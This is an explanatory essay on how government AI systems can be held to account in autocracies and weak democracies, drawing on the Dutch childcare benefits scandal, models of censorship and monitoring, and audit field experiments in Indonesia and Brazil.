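# Accountability for government AI where independent press and courts are weak

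## What accountability requires, and what is missing where courts and the press are weak

Government AI is software that learns from data or scores people, and that public bodies use to make, prepare or enforce decisions. Tax offices, welfare agencies, police forces and courts run it, often to pick the few cases that deserve an official's attention out of a large number. When such software does harm in a democracy, the public tends to hear of it from a journalist, a judge or an opposition politician. Most of the world's people live in countries where those critics are weak or under the government's control. Ombudsmen, auditors and ruling-party inspectors still operate there, and treaty bodies and rights groups work from abroad. How much these bodies can make up for weak critics depends on what journalists, judges and opposition politicians do to hold a government to account.

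### What government AI does

In 2010 France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, began to run a statistical model over the households that receive its payments. Each month the model estimates how likely an overpayment is for every household, on a scale from zero to one, and inspectors start with the highest scores. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions and published an analysis in 2023, which found that a low income or unemployment raised a household's score. The score does not itself take money from anyone, but it largely determines who has to show an inspector their bank statements.

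In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of the ride on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for holding a demonstration without notice. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights concluded that police had used face recognition both to identify him from the pictures and to find him on the metro's cameras. No police record mentioned the technology, so the judges inferred its use from the speed of the arrest and the Russian government's failure to offer any other explanation.

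New York City opened a chatbot for small businesses in October 2023. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a technology news outlet, asked it questions, and its answers included the false statement that an employer may take a cut of workers' tips. Such a chatbot makes no decisions, but a shop owner may act on its answers. Other tools are more directly involved in decisions. Since 2024, judges in Shenzhen, in southern China, have used a system that drafts judgments for them.

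People harmed by government software often have trouble noticing that software caused the harm. A French family meets the inspector but never sees the score, and Glukhin had to persuade a court that face recognition had played any part in his case. Chatbots are easier to check, because anyone can compare their answers with the law.

### Accountability and its four jobs

Much of the later writing on accountability starts from a definition that public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes accountability as a relation between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

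An agency that publishes its source code but answers to nobody is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable, because no particular forum is questioning it. The consequences need only be possible, so an official who goes before a tribunal and is cleared has still given an account.

Bovens observed that ombudsmen and audit offices fit his definition awkwardly, because they can rarely punish anyone. They get what power they have from the minister or parliament they report to, an arrangement he calls "diagonal" accountability. In a country where ministers and parliament take orders from the ruler, an ombudsman's power therefore depends on the ruler.

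The definition also starts only once an official is before a forum. Before that, someone has to notice the wrong, and someone has to tell people who can act on it. Accountability therefore requires four steps: detecting a wrong, making it known, judging it and imposing consequences.

When software is involved, detecting a wrong usually requires access to the system or a view of many cases at once, since one refused application looks much like another. Making a wrong known means telling someone outside the office that committed it. That audience may be the public or a handful of people in the capital, and the difference matters a great deal. Judging means comparing what happened with a rule, so the forum needs someone who can explain the decision. But the statistician who trained a model, the manager who set the threshold and the clerk who followed the result can each blame the other two.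 Consequences include repairing the damage, for example by repaying money or switching a system off, as well as punishing the people responsible.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has a free press and independent courts, and one of the best-documented scandals involving government AI happened there. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the account later. The tax administration applied the law so that parents who could not prove they had paid their own share had to return the entire year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

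From 2013 the administration also ran a self-learning risk model over applications. Amnesty International reconstructed how it worked in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model gave each application a risk score, and lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score. Officials manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications with no indication of why they had scored high.

Tens of thousands of parents ended up with debts they should never have had. The model was only one cause. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents on their books, and the repayment rule ruined parents over small errors, however their cases had begun. The scandal is evidence about a harsh welfare system that included AI, and it would probably have happened in some form without the AI.

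| Job | Who did it in the Netherlands |
|---|---|
| Detecting the wrong | Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez; the National Ombudsman, who investigated the treatment of some 230 families (2017) |
| Making it known | Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws; the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, through persistent questions to ministers |
| Judging it | The Council of State, the highest administrative court, which abandoned the all-or-nothing repayment rule in October 2019; the data protection authority (2020); a parliamentary committee of inquiry (December 2020) |
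| Imposing consequences | The junior finance minister resigned (December 2019), then the whole cabinet (January 2021); the state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged; the data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million |

The process was less orderly than it appears in the table. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, advised in a memo that the administration had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. Upward reporting, in which lower officials pass complaints and findings to their superiors, had failed even in a country where nobody risks prison for reporting bad news. The ombudsman publicly reached a similar conclusion to Palmen's in August 2017, and the first families received compensation more than two years later.

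The courts were slow too, and the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before it changed course. An independent judiciary did not by itself protect these parents. But they could also turn to reporters and members of parliament, who kept pursuing the case while the highest court was still siding with the tax administration. In a country with only one forum, people have nowhere else to turn if it fails them.

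The risk model came to light late. Parents and the ombudsman had complained about the stopped payments and impossible demands for paperwork that they could see. The role of nationality in the scoring emerged after reporters had begun asking about nationality and the data protection authority had used its legal powers to examine the administration's systems. The cabinet fell, but the consequences were milder than that suggests. An election was due two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte won it and stayed in office, and prosecutors declined to bring charges.

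### Mistakes, local abuse and ordered abuse

Whether a check works depends a good deal on who, if anyone, intended the harm. A *mistake* is a wrong outcome that no one in government intended. The New York chatbot's advice on tips is one example. Many of the false debts that Australia's automated Robodebt scheme raised against welfare recipients were also mistakes, on a far larger scale.

*Local abuse* is misuse by officials against the wishes or rules of the national leadership. In 2022, for example, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of would-be protesters red to stop them travelling. *Ordered abuse* is harm that the national leadership wants or approves. Glukhin's arrest looks like ordered abuse because police used a camera network that the authorities had built, the Russian courts upheld the fine, and the government defended it before the European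 judges.

A unit that reports only to the leadership may be good at finding local abuse, which the leadership also wants to stop. It is useless against abuse the leadership ordered, since its findings go only to the people who gave the order. Mistakes are an intermediate case, because a ruler may well want to know that a benefits model is cutting off the wrong families but may also want to keep it secret.

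Some cases don't fit clearly into one category. After a gang obtained Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians, ministers and parliament demanded a hard line on fraud. The tax administration took one and bankrupted honest parents, which no minister had set out to do. It helps to ask what the leadership would have done had it known the facts at the time, but a government whose orders come to light can always blame a local official. In autocracies, the leadership controls the record, so some abuse recorded as local may have been ordered from above.

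### The mechanisms that remain

An *ombudsman* is a public office that investigates complaints against the administration. Parliament usually appoints the holder, though in some countries the president does. The office can call for files and question officials about a complaint, but it can usually only recommend a remedy.

An *internal audit unit* is a group of staff inside a ministry or ruling party who check its offices. The leadership appoints them, receives their reports, and decides whether a finding leads to a dismissal or a trial. The auditors can see nearly everything below the leadership, including records that no outsider would know to ask for.

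A *state audit institution* is the national body that audits public spending and performance, such as a court of audit. Its head is typically voted in by parliament or appointed by the head of state. Its auditors have a legal right to accounts and records, but in most countries acting on their findings is up to parliament, ministers or prosecutors.

A *register* is a published list of the algorithms a government uses, with a description of each. The agencies that run the systems normally write the entries, and nobody is appointed to investigate. Readers see only what the agencies chose to enter, unless a separate law gives them a right to more. A *filing* is a submission of details about a system to a regulator, which may publish only part of them. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, work this way for internet companies.

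*International reporting* is scrutiny from abroad by treaty bodies, lenders, foreign media and rights groups. The government under scrutiny does not appoint them, though states jointly elect the members of treaty bodies. Their information comes from what the government hands over and from exiles, leaked files and local contacts. They can seldom compel the government to do anything, although a lender can withhold money.

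In the Glukhin case, an outside court exposed and judged a wrong, but no one could impose a consequence. The European Court of Human Rights found against Russia and awarded damages, but the Council of Europe had expelled Russia the year before, and the Russian government no longer carried out the court's judgments.

An internal audit unit can detect a wrong and trigger punishment without the public or the victims learning of it. An ombudsman can detect, publicise and judge a wrong, but must rely on others to act on its findings. A register mostly helps other people detect wrongs, so it depends on someone using it.

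### How common weak courts and a weak press are

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden classifies countries by type of government, using ratings of their political institutions from several thousand scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, live in the autocracies. Because the experts' ratings carry a margin of error, the number of autocracies could be anywhere between 84 and 105.

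Thirty-five of the 92 are closed autocracies, where people cannot choose the head of government in a multiparty election and lack basic freedoms of speech and association. They include China, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, and are home to 28% of the world's people. The other 57 are electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but fall too far short on freedom of expression, freedom of association or free and fair voting to count as democracies. Another 46% of the world's people live in these countries, which include India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Singapore.

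Nord and colleagues find that government censorship of the media grew substantially worse in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, more countries than for any other indicator they track. Self-censorship by journalists worsened in 39 countries and harassment of journalists in 34. To count, a country's score must have dropped by at least half a point, on a scale that for most indicators runs from zero to four, and by more than measurement error could explain. In 31 countries the legislature also became less able to investigate unconstitutional conduct by the executive, the job Omtzigt and Leijten's colleagues did in the Dutch inquiry.

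Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation in Paris, reached similar findings by its own method. Its 2025 index rated conditions for journalism "very serious", the worst of five grades, in 42 of 180 countries and territories, home to more than half of the world's population. In 160 of the 180, news outlets achieved financial stability with difficulty or not at all. Even where a newspaper is free to publish, it will not reconstruct a scoring model if it cannot pay a reporter for three months' work.

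The best-known measure for courts is the Rule of Law Index, which the World Justice Project (2025) compiles each year from surveys of households and of legal practitioners and scholars in 143 countries and jurisdictions. It covers eight dimensions, ranging from constraints on government to order and security. The 2026 edition appeared on 21 October. According to Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026), a Spanish news report on that edition, 62% of countries scored lower than a year before. Judicial limits on government power weakened in 63% of them and freedom of opinion and expression in 64%.

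A year earlier, the World Justice Project (2025) recorded declines in judicial limits on government in 61% of countries and in freedom of expression in 73%. Declines in free expression have therefore become slightly less widespread, while declines in judicial limits have not. These percentages show how many countries declined but not by how much. China's overall score fell by less than 1%, yet it counts as much toward the 62% as a country whose score collapsed.

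A country's overall rank in the index can also overstate how far its courts limit the government. Libertad Digital reports that China ranks 92nd and Russia 121st of 143, yet few would conclude that Chinese judges restrain the Communist Party. The total also rewards public order and working regulation, in which a capable autocracy can do well. The separate scores on limits to government are a better guide to accountability. One of them covers independent auditing and review, which might stand in for judges and reporters. The European law journal eucrim reports from the 2025 edition that oversight institutions lost independence in a majority of states, so these substitutes are under pressure in many of the places that need them.

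Closed autocracies leave the least room for accountability. Without a legal opposition or a press that can publish against the leadership's wishes, the checks that remain inside the country are mostly the state's and the party's own, and only outsiders can speak freely. In electoral autocracies, opposition members sit in parliament, judges sometimes rule against a ministry, and some newspapers still print what embarrasses the government. When the 2026 index ranked Venezuela last in the world, the Maracaibo daily La Verdad reported it in *Venezuela se mantiene en el último lugar* (2026), crediting the Spanish news agency EFE. International reporting can reach readers in such a country through its own press, whereas in China censors can close that route.

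Poor or small democracies have a different problem. Nord and colleagues class Malawi, Liberia, Timor-Leste and the Solomon Islands as electoral democracies, and critics of the government there are in much less danger than critics in Belarus. But such countries tend to lack staff and money. Scores on the Rule of Law Index rise with income. Libertad Digital reports that countries with output per head above the world average of $14,406 score 0.68 or more out of 1. That can only be true as an average, since Hungary is well above that income and scored about 0.5 in recent editions.

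Auditors' technical capacity and their political freedom vary independently. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies with competent administrations, and their auditors could presumably test a scoring model if their superiors wanted them to. An auditor in Malawi does not answer to such superiors and may have a full legal right to a system's records, but may have nobody in the office who can read the code.

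## Theory: why rulers allow some checks and not others

An auditor in Singapore who can test a scoring model will do so only if a superior wants the result. Rulers often want it because they depend on officials who know more than they do. A minister can see that a district office stopped 400 benefit payments last month, but only the office knows how many of those families were entitled to the money. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the ruler) relies on an agent whose interests are different and whose actions the principal cannot observe.

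A monitor sent to watch the official also knows things that the ruler does not, and an official with something to hide can pay for the monitor's silence. Even without a bribe, bad news reaches the ruler slowly. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, recall that local authorities in China learned of the SARS outbreak in November 2002 and took no real action until the end of March 2003. Beijing hospitals hid patients or moved them when World Health Organization officials visited. The leadership had forbidden newspapers to report the organization's global warning, which silenced a source that might have told it what its own hospitals were doing.

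### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual terms for monitoring come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In a "police patrol", the overseer actively looks for problems. With a "fire alarm", the overseer gives citizens a way to complain and waits for them to use it. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about the US Congress, which seemed to neglect the agencies it had set up. They argued that a legislature that rarely patrols may be relying on alarms, which take less of its time and effort.

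Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describe both kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators read documents, commission studies, make field visits and hold hearings. For "fire alarm" oversight to work, citizens and interest groups need access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together.

Internal audit units and courts of audit act as patrols, looking for problems themselves. An ombudsman mostly responds to alarms, or complaints from the public, and a register gives people information they need to raise them. Alarms pose a problem for autocrats that they do not pose for Congress, because an opposition also needs information, courts and collective action. Autocrats therefore tend to allow only individual complaints to a government office about a single case. A ruler benefits when a farmer writes to the provincial capital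 about a corrupt official, but is threatened if a hundred farmers discover that they have written the same letter.

Government AI makes alarms less reliable in another way, because people rarely complain about a score they never see. Overseeing hidden scoring therefore requires patrols.

Whether insiders or outsiders should do the patrolling is a separate choice, and both have drawbacks. According to *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, internal overseers tend to be biased against the people the agency deals with, while external overseers make officials worry too much about investigations. In an office that uses scoring software, a worried official may follow the score every time because that is the easiest decision to defend.

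### Why oil lets a dictator do without a free press

Egorov and colleagues model the ruler's problem formally. A dictator chooses a policy. A competent dictator always chooses the right one, and an inept dictator does so only some of the time. Each official who carries out the policy then either works, which takes effort, or shirks. Public services improve only if the policy was right and the official worked. The dictator cannot observe effort and can pay officials only for reported success.

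Egorov and colleagues use illustrative numbers in which effort costs an official 2 and an inept dictator's policies are right 40% of the time. An official who works will then succeed only 40% of the time, so the bonus for success must be at least 5 to make the effort worthwhile. The dictator pays it 40% of the time, at an average cost of 2.

If the press is free, the dictator's average cost stays at 2, because no official can bribe every newspaper. But an official can bribe a secret service. An official who has failed stands to lose a bonus of 5 and will offer up to 5 to hide the failure, so the dictator must promise the secret service 5 for every failure it reports. The dictator now pays 5 whatever happens, to the official after a success and to the secret service after a failure. No bribes are paid, but preventing them raises the average cost from 2 to 5.

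A free press is cheaper, but citizens read it too. Each of them knows about their own hardship, but nobody wants to revolt alone. When a report of failure is published, everyone learns that the ruler is inept and that everyone else now knows it. In the model, one such report brings the ruler down. Under censorship the truth still leaks out sometimes, and leaks are more likely in countries with more democratic institutions.

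An inept dictator therefore has three options: a free press, a censored press with a secret service, or a censored press with no monitoring, in which case officials shirk and the economy yields no tax. The table shows the value of each option to the dictator when there is a 20% chance that the truth leaks. This value is the income per period divided by (1 − 0.9 × the chance of surviving the period), where 0.9 is the weight the dictator gives to the next period.

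| Choice | Income per period | Chance of survival | Value with no oil | Value with oil income of 5 | Value with oil income of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free press | oil + 1.2 | 40% | 1.9 | 9.7 | 17.5 |
| Secret service | oil − 1.8 | 88% | −8.7 | 15.4 | 39.4 |
| No monitoring | oil only | 80% | 0 | 17.9 | 35.7 |

A dictator without oil depends on taxes, so he needs officials who do their jobs and tolerates a free press that checks them. Oil makes staying in power more valuable, and a free press is the riskiest way to check officials. A dictator with a moderate oil income checks nobody, and only a richer one finds a secret service worth paying for. So some rulers may lack working auditors because they gain too little from good administration to pay for them.

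Egorov and colleagues tested the link with oil by comparing press freedom scores from Freedom House, a US research and advocacy organisation, with proven oil reserves between 1993 and 2004. They followed each country over time, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as colonial history. In a country with the lowest democracy score, a doubling of reserves went with a fall of about 2.8 points on the 100-point press scale. The effect shrank as the democracy score rose and vanished in full democracies. Countries with freer media were also rated higher for government effectiveness.

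The 2.8-point effect is modest, and the data cover newspapers and broadcasters, so they do not test the part of the model about secret services. Egorov and colleagues suggest that the trade-off also applies to other institutions that bring information together, such as free local elections and independent associations. An ombudsman who publishes findings fits that description, while an audit unit that reports in secret is closer to the secret service.

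### How much bad news a ruler can allow

In that model the press is either free or censored, but real autocracies often allow some criticism and forbid the rest. Peter Lorentzen, a political scientist, built a model of how they decide which criticism to allow. The fullest account is his draft *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009).

A central government rules over many communities, each with its own local official, who may get a chance to steal. A community can be badly off because its official is corrupt or because times are hard, and the government cannot tell which. Journalists report on communities that are badly off, and the government punishes their officials. The government decides in advance how many such reports to allow, and censors block any beyond that limit.

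Letting more reports through makes it easier for rulers to keep officials honest. If exposure is likely, a moderate penalty is enough to deter theft. Lorentzen assumes that the burden of punishing officials rises faster than the severity of the punishment, so punishing many officials mildly is less of a burden than punishing a few harshly. But the more reports communities read, the more communities they expect to join a revolt, and beyond a certain point revolt looks worthwhile.

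A limit set somewhat below that point solves the government's problem. When times are good, reporting never reaches the limit, and citizens learn the true state of the country, which is not bad enough for a revolt. When times are bad, reporting stops at the limit, and citizens know only that things are at least that bad, so they cannot tell whether enough others would join a revolt. But the limit also keeps the government from learning about the officials whom journalists would have exposed next.

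Shadmehr and Bernhardt's *State Censorship* finds that a ruler would gain from a binding promise to censor slightly less, because citizens would then take an absence of news as a better sign. Without a binding promise, the ruler gives in to the temptation to suppress each bad story. The government in Lorentzen's model can keep to its limit on censorship only because its control over officials depends on their fear of exposure.

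His evidence comes from China. The newspaper Southern Weekend reported in 2000 that faulty blood collection had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV, and a television journalist revealed in 2007 that brick kilns in Shanxi were using enslaved workers. Reporters could expose minor officials ("swat flies") but not the leadership ("beat tigers"). The Central Propaganda Department often let reporting on a scandal run for a while and then stopped it. Producers of one investigative programme on state television reportedly had a quota for negative stories. These examples fit the model, but a government that censored case by case, without any such plan, might produce much the same pattern.

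The published version, *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014), adds information that the government cannot control, such as news on the internet. Suppose the censors think the country can safely hear 20 damaging stories a month. If 5 now spread online whatever the censors do, they will let newspapers print only 15. Citizens are as well informed as before, but the press is less free.

Kocak and Kıbrıs (2022), in *Social Media and Press Freedom*, reach a similar result with a different argument. A government can ignore a small critical newspaper as long as few people read it. Once readers can share its articles widely, the government has to silence it or give up control of the press, and a ruler with a lot to lose will silence it. In their data on 160 countries from 2000 to 2015, wider internet access was associated with more press freedom in countries whose press Freedom House had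 rated "Free" in 2000, and with less in "Partly Free" countries. The association was also negative in "Not Free" countries, but too weak to distinguish from chance. This suggests that leaked files and reports from abroad about government AI might lead a ruler to restrict the checks at home.

### What deters an official

In both models, the official weighs the gain from misuse against the expected penalty. Suppose an official can gain 100 by misusing a scoring system, say by clearing friends' applications, and would suffer a penalty of 500 if the ruler found out. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 50, so an official who thinks only of gain will misuse the system. At 40%, it is 200, and the same official stays honest. The expected penalty equals the gain at 20%.

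If the monitor still discovers 40% of cases but suppresses 60% of its findings, for money or to protect a colleague, the official's risk of punishment falls to 16% and the expected penalty falls from 200 to 80, so misuse becomes profitable again.

The ruler could raise the penalty above 625, but a caught official would then offer a larger bribe. To outbid the official, the ruler would have to pay the monitor as much as the official stands to lose, as in the model of the secret service. That payment would give the monitor a strong incentive to invent cases and blackmail honest officials. Egorov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a monitor can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

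A second source of information can be a better option, even if it is weak. If victims can reach the ruler by a route that the monitor does not control, and this exposes only 10% of cases, the combined risk rises from 16% to 24.4%. The expected penalty rises to 122, which is enough to deter misuse. Some dictators, including Idi Amin in Uganda and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, kept several security services. Egorov and colleagues explain that rival services are less able to collude with officials but cost more and are more likely to leak.

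These calculations assume that officials know the risk of misusing a system and act only on self-interest. An official who underestimates the risk may misuse the system anyway, and one with a conscience may refuse to, however low the risk.

### What to expect for each kind of wrong

Rulers usually want to know about costly mistakes. Wrongful benefit payments drain the treasury, so auditors can expect support for finding them. Wrongful refusals save the treasury money, so a ruler has little reason to look for them until the affected families protest. It also matters whose mistake it is. If a city's system uses a bad threshold, the leadership can blame the city and let a newspaper report it. A faulty national model reflects badly on the leadership itself, so the theory implies that auditors will examine it in private, if at all.

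The interests of ruler and victim come closest in cases of local abuse, so one would expect the ruler to allow complaints, inspections and some press coverage there, and to cut back the coverage when discontent is high. There are signs of such timing. *Scaling Authoritarian Information Control*, an article that builds on Lorentzen's model, describes how China banned "overly entertaining" television shows for a hundred days from August 2019 because of the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic. The calculation above also implies that monitors from the same city will be of little use, since they have the most to gain from a deal. Field experiments and leaked records of hidden complaints, both from China, allow a closer test of both points.

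An official ordered to commit abuse faces no penalty for obeying and perhaps a heavy one for refusing. Monitors may even make such abuse worse. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Jie (Jason) Lian points out that surveillance still needs people to act on it, and that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. A ruler who worries about that will use inspectors to catch the police officer who lets a protester go.

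Rulers also gain from hiding such abuse. Talgatova's (2026) research review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, cites studies in which disguised repression was more effective at reducing public support for dissidents. She also reports that Chinese authorities have selectively deleted criminal cases from the public database of court judgments. A register of algorithms in such a country could omit the systems that matter most, even if every entry were accurate.

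### What the models leave out

The theoretical models are about people who know that they are doing wrong or not trying. A statistician who never checked whether an AI model fails more often for migrants gains nothing by not checking, and no penalty will deter an error that nobody has noticed. Heavy penalties may even encourage staff to hide the error once they notice it. Even if a ruler wants an audit, it won't help if no auditor can read the code.

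Both models also treat the leadership as a single actor. Lorentzen accepts that his policy needs a fairly unified leadership and a disciplined propaganda department. Where factions compete, an official's risk depends on who their patron is, and one faction can use an audit finding against another. Repression may also be meant to satisfy insiders. An article in Fortune (2026) gives the example of Mexico's presidents, who cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated in order to compensate their party's elite for reforms that threatened its influence. In such a case, the leadership gains from harm that would look pointless if it were worried only about a revolt.

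The models also leave out foreign governments and lenders. A lender can make an audit a condition of a loan, and a ruler who needs the money may accept a check that the models would rule out. Egorov and colleagues consider whether oil matters because it lets rulers resist foreign pressure for a free press. They reject the idea because the link between oil and press freedom remains after they allow for national income and government spending. That does not settle the question, because a country's income is a poor measure of how much it depends on foreign lenders.

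### Whether AI solves the ruler's problem

If rulers could use software to learn what officials and citizens are doing, they would no longer need to tolerate the press or complaints as sources of information. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI only hides the autocrat's lack of knowledge. A warning system needs a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the police chase innocent people and cause resentment, and if it is high, they miss real opponents.

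They support this with the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably flag all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless people. Citizens also change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. An earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), argues that frightened people reveal less, so the most repressive states have the least informative data to train their AI on.

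The arithmetic is correct, but Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate its force when they write that no amount of processing power can change it. A system with 99.99% accuracy would flag about 100 harmless people instead of 10,000, and a second, independent check with a 1% error rate would also cut the 10,000 to about 100. Either improvement would remove the dilemma for a ruler who does not mind detaining 100 innocent people.

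False alarms are a much bigger problem when looking for dissidents than when looking for misconduct by officials, because dissidents are rare and misconduct in office may not be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 local offices abuse a system. A test that is 99% accurate would flag nearly all of the 50 and only nine or ten honest offices, so about five in six of its alarms would be right. That would give a central inspector a good list to start from. AI may therefore be better at policing a ruler's own officials than at finding hidden opponents.

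Distorted data are a more serious problem when AI monitors officials than when it monitors citizens, because the offices under inspection often enter the data themselves. The people who maintain the software, set its thresholds and read its alerts can also take bribes. Officials have less room to cheat when the data come from elsewhere, such as bank transfers or satellite images. In that case, AI might make it cheaper to monitor officials through a secret service, which in the model of Egorov and colleagues leads fewer rulers to choose a free press.

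Rulers may also be content with some ignorance. In *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) re-examine the old claim that repression weakens dictators by hiding discontent from them. They note that heavy repression also makes the ruler's popularity unclear to the opposition. When the government in Lorentzen's model stops the reporting, it too accepts knowing less so that its opponents know less.

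A ruler's beliefs about AI could matter as much as AI's actual capabilities. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that leaders will be tempted to mistake measurement for knowledge. A leader who trusts the dashboard may close the complaint offices, which provided the second source of information that made misuse unprofitable in the example above. The officials who supply the dashboard's data would then have less to fear from reporting no problems, so it would keep showing few.

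## Field experiments with government audits

Rulers can send auditors to check what officials report, and economists have tested how much this helps by using lotteries to decide which places auditors visit, or who picks and pays the auditors. The best-known studies covered village roads in Indonesia, municipal grants in Brazil and factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. None involved software, and all three countries held competitive elections at the time. But an official who pads an invoice and one who tampers with a benefits file weigh similar risks, so the results are a reasonable guide to deterring misuse of government AI, though a weaker guide to preventing honest mistakes.

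### The threat of a visit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. In 2003, each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using money from a national programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects, but villagers in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before building began that an audit was certain.

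Stolen money rarely shows up in the accounts, because thieves make sure the receipts add up. Olken therefore sent engineers to the finished roads. They dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random spots in every road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and buyers and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had cost and compared the estimate with what the village said it had spent. Because some material is lost even in honest projects, such as sand that blows off the truck, his team also built four short test roads, measured everything that went into them, and dug them up to see how much a survey would miss. The engineers worked separately from the government's auditors, and villagers did not know about the survey until it began.

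In villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing. Where an audit was certain, 19.2% was missing. The 8.5-point gap is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.058). It becomes significant when Olken also counts culverts and retaining walls, and shrinks to 4.8 points when he compares only villages in the same district and at the same stage of the programme. The true effect could therefore be well below eight points, though all his estimates show less money missing where audits were certain. The audits cost about $335 per village and cut theft by about $468.

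The engineers measured the roads before the main round of audits. A few villages had received an early visit during construction, and they did no better than villages still waiting for theirs. The threat of an audit, rather than any correction the auditors ordered, seems to have reduced the theft.

Brazil used a similar threat on a national scale. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. They inspected randomly selected federally funded projects, such as school buildings or medicine purchases. The CGU published each report online and sent it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local council. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits.

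Auditors can measure corruption only in the places they audit, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities selected for audit in the same lottery, some for the first time and others after an earlier audit. Only chance determined which municipalities had been audited before. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities.

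That figure probably understates the effect, because news of audits spread. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption. Neighbours' audits had no measurable effect in municipalities without local media. Under censorship, an audit may therefore deter only the office being audited, unless the leadership passes the findings on to other officials.

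A mayor's chance of an audit during a four-year term ranged from about 9% to 26%, depending on the state. Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, in which the CGU warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The warning raised their chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Indonesia, raising the chance of an audit by 96 points cut missing spending by about 30%. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that auditors can achieve much of the effect without visiting everyone.

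### What auditors did not check

Village officials who expected an audit stole less, but they gave more jobs to their relatives. In those villages, relatives of the head of the road project were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it, and relatives of other village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had such work. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but did not ask who had worked on it. Officials under scrutiny may simply have wanted workers they could trust, but Olken finds this less likely because other well-connected villagers gained no such advantage. He calls the evidence only suggestive.

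Avis and colleagues looked for a similar shift in Brazil and found that audited mayors did not switch to other methods of fraud or move spending to sectors where fraud is harder to detect. One likely reason is that the CGU's choice of programmes varied from one lottery to the next, so mayors could not tell which accounts they could safely steal from.

The Brazilian audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete forms or badly stored medical supplies. This fits the theory that penalties deter only people who know they are doing wrong. An audit can still find errors in a badly tested model and get them fixed, but the prospect of an audit may do little to prevent them.

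Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied how the same audits affected bureaucrats rather than mayors. They found that only managerial practices improved, and only for four years in highly corrupt municipalities. The audits removed corrupt politicians from office without making the staff beneath them less corrupt. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding on mismanagement, but they are a reason for caution about scoring systems, which bureaucrats run.

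### Villagers as inspectors

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Each village held meetings where the building team explained its spending, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head issued the invitations. In some villages, Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, it also attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, which villagers returned to a sealed box.

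Invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing sand and gravel. Workers have a personal reason to speak up when their own wages disappear, whereas the loss from a thin layer of gravel is small for each person.

The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points when schoolchildren took them home, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Comments on the forms the heads distributed were also more favourable, apparently because the heads had given them to people who would praise the project.

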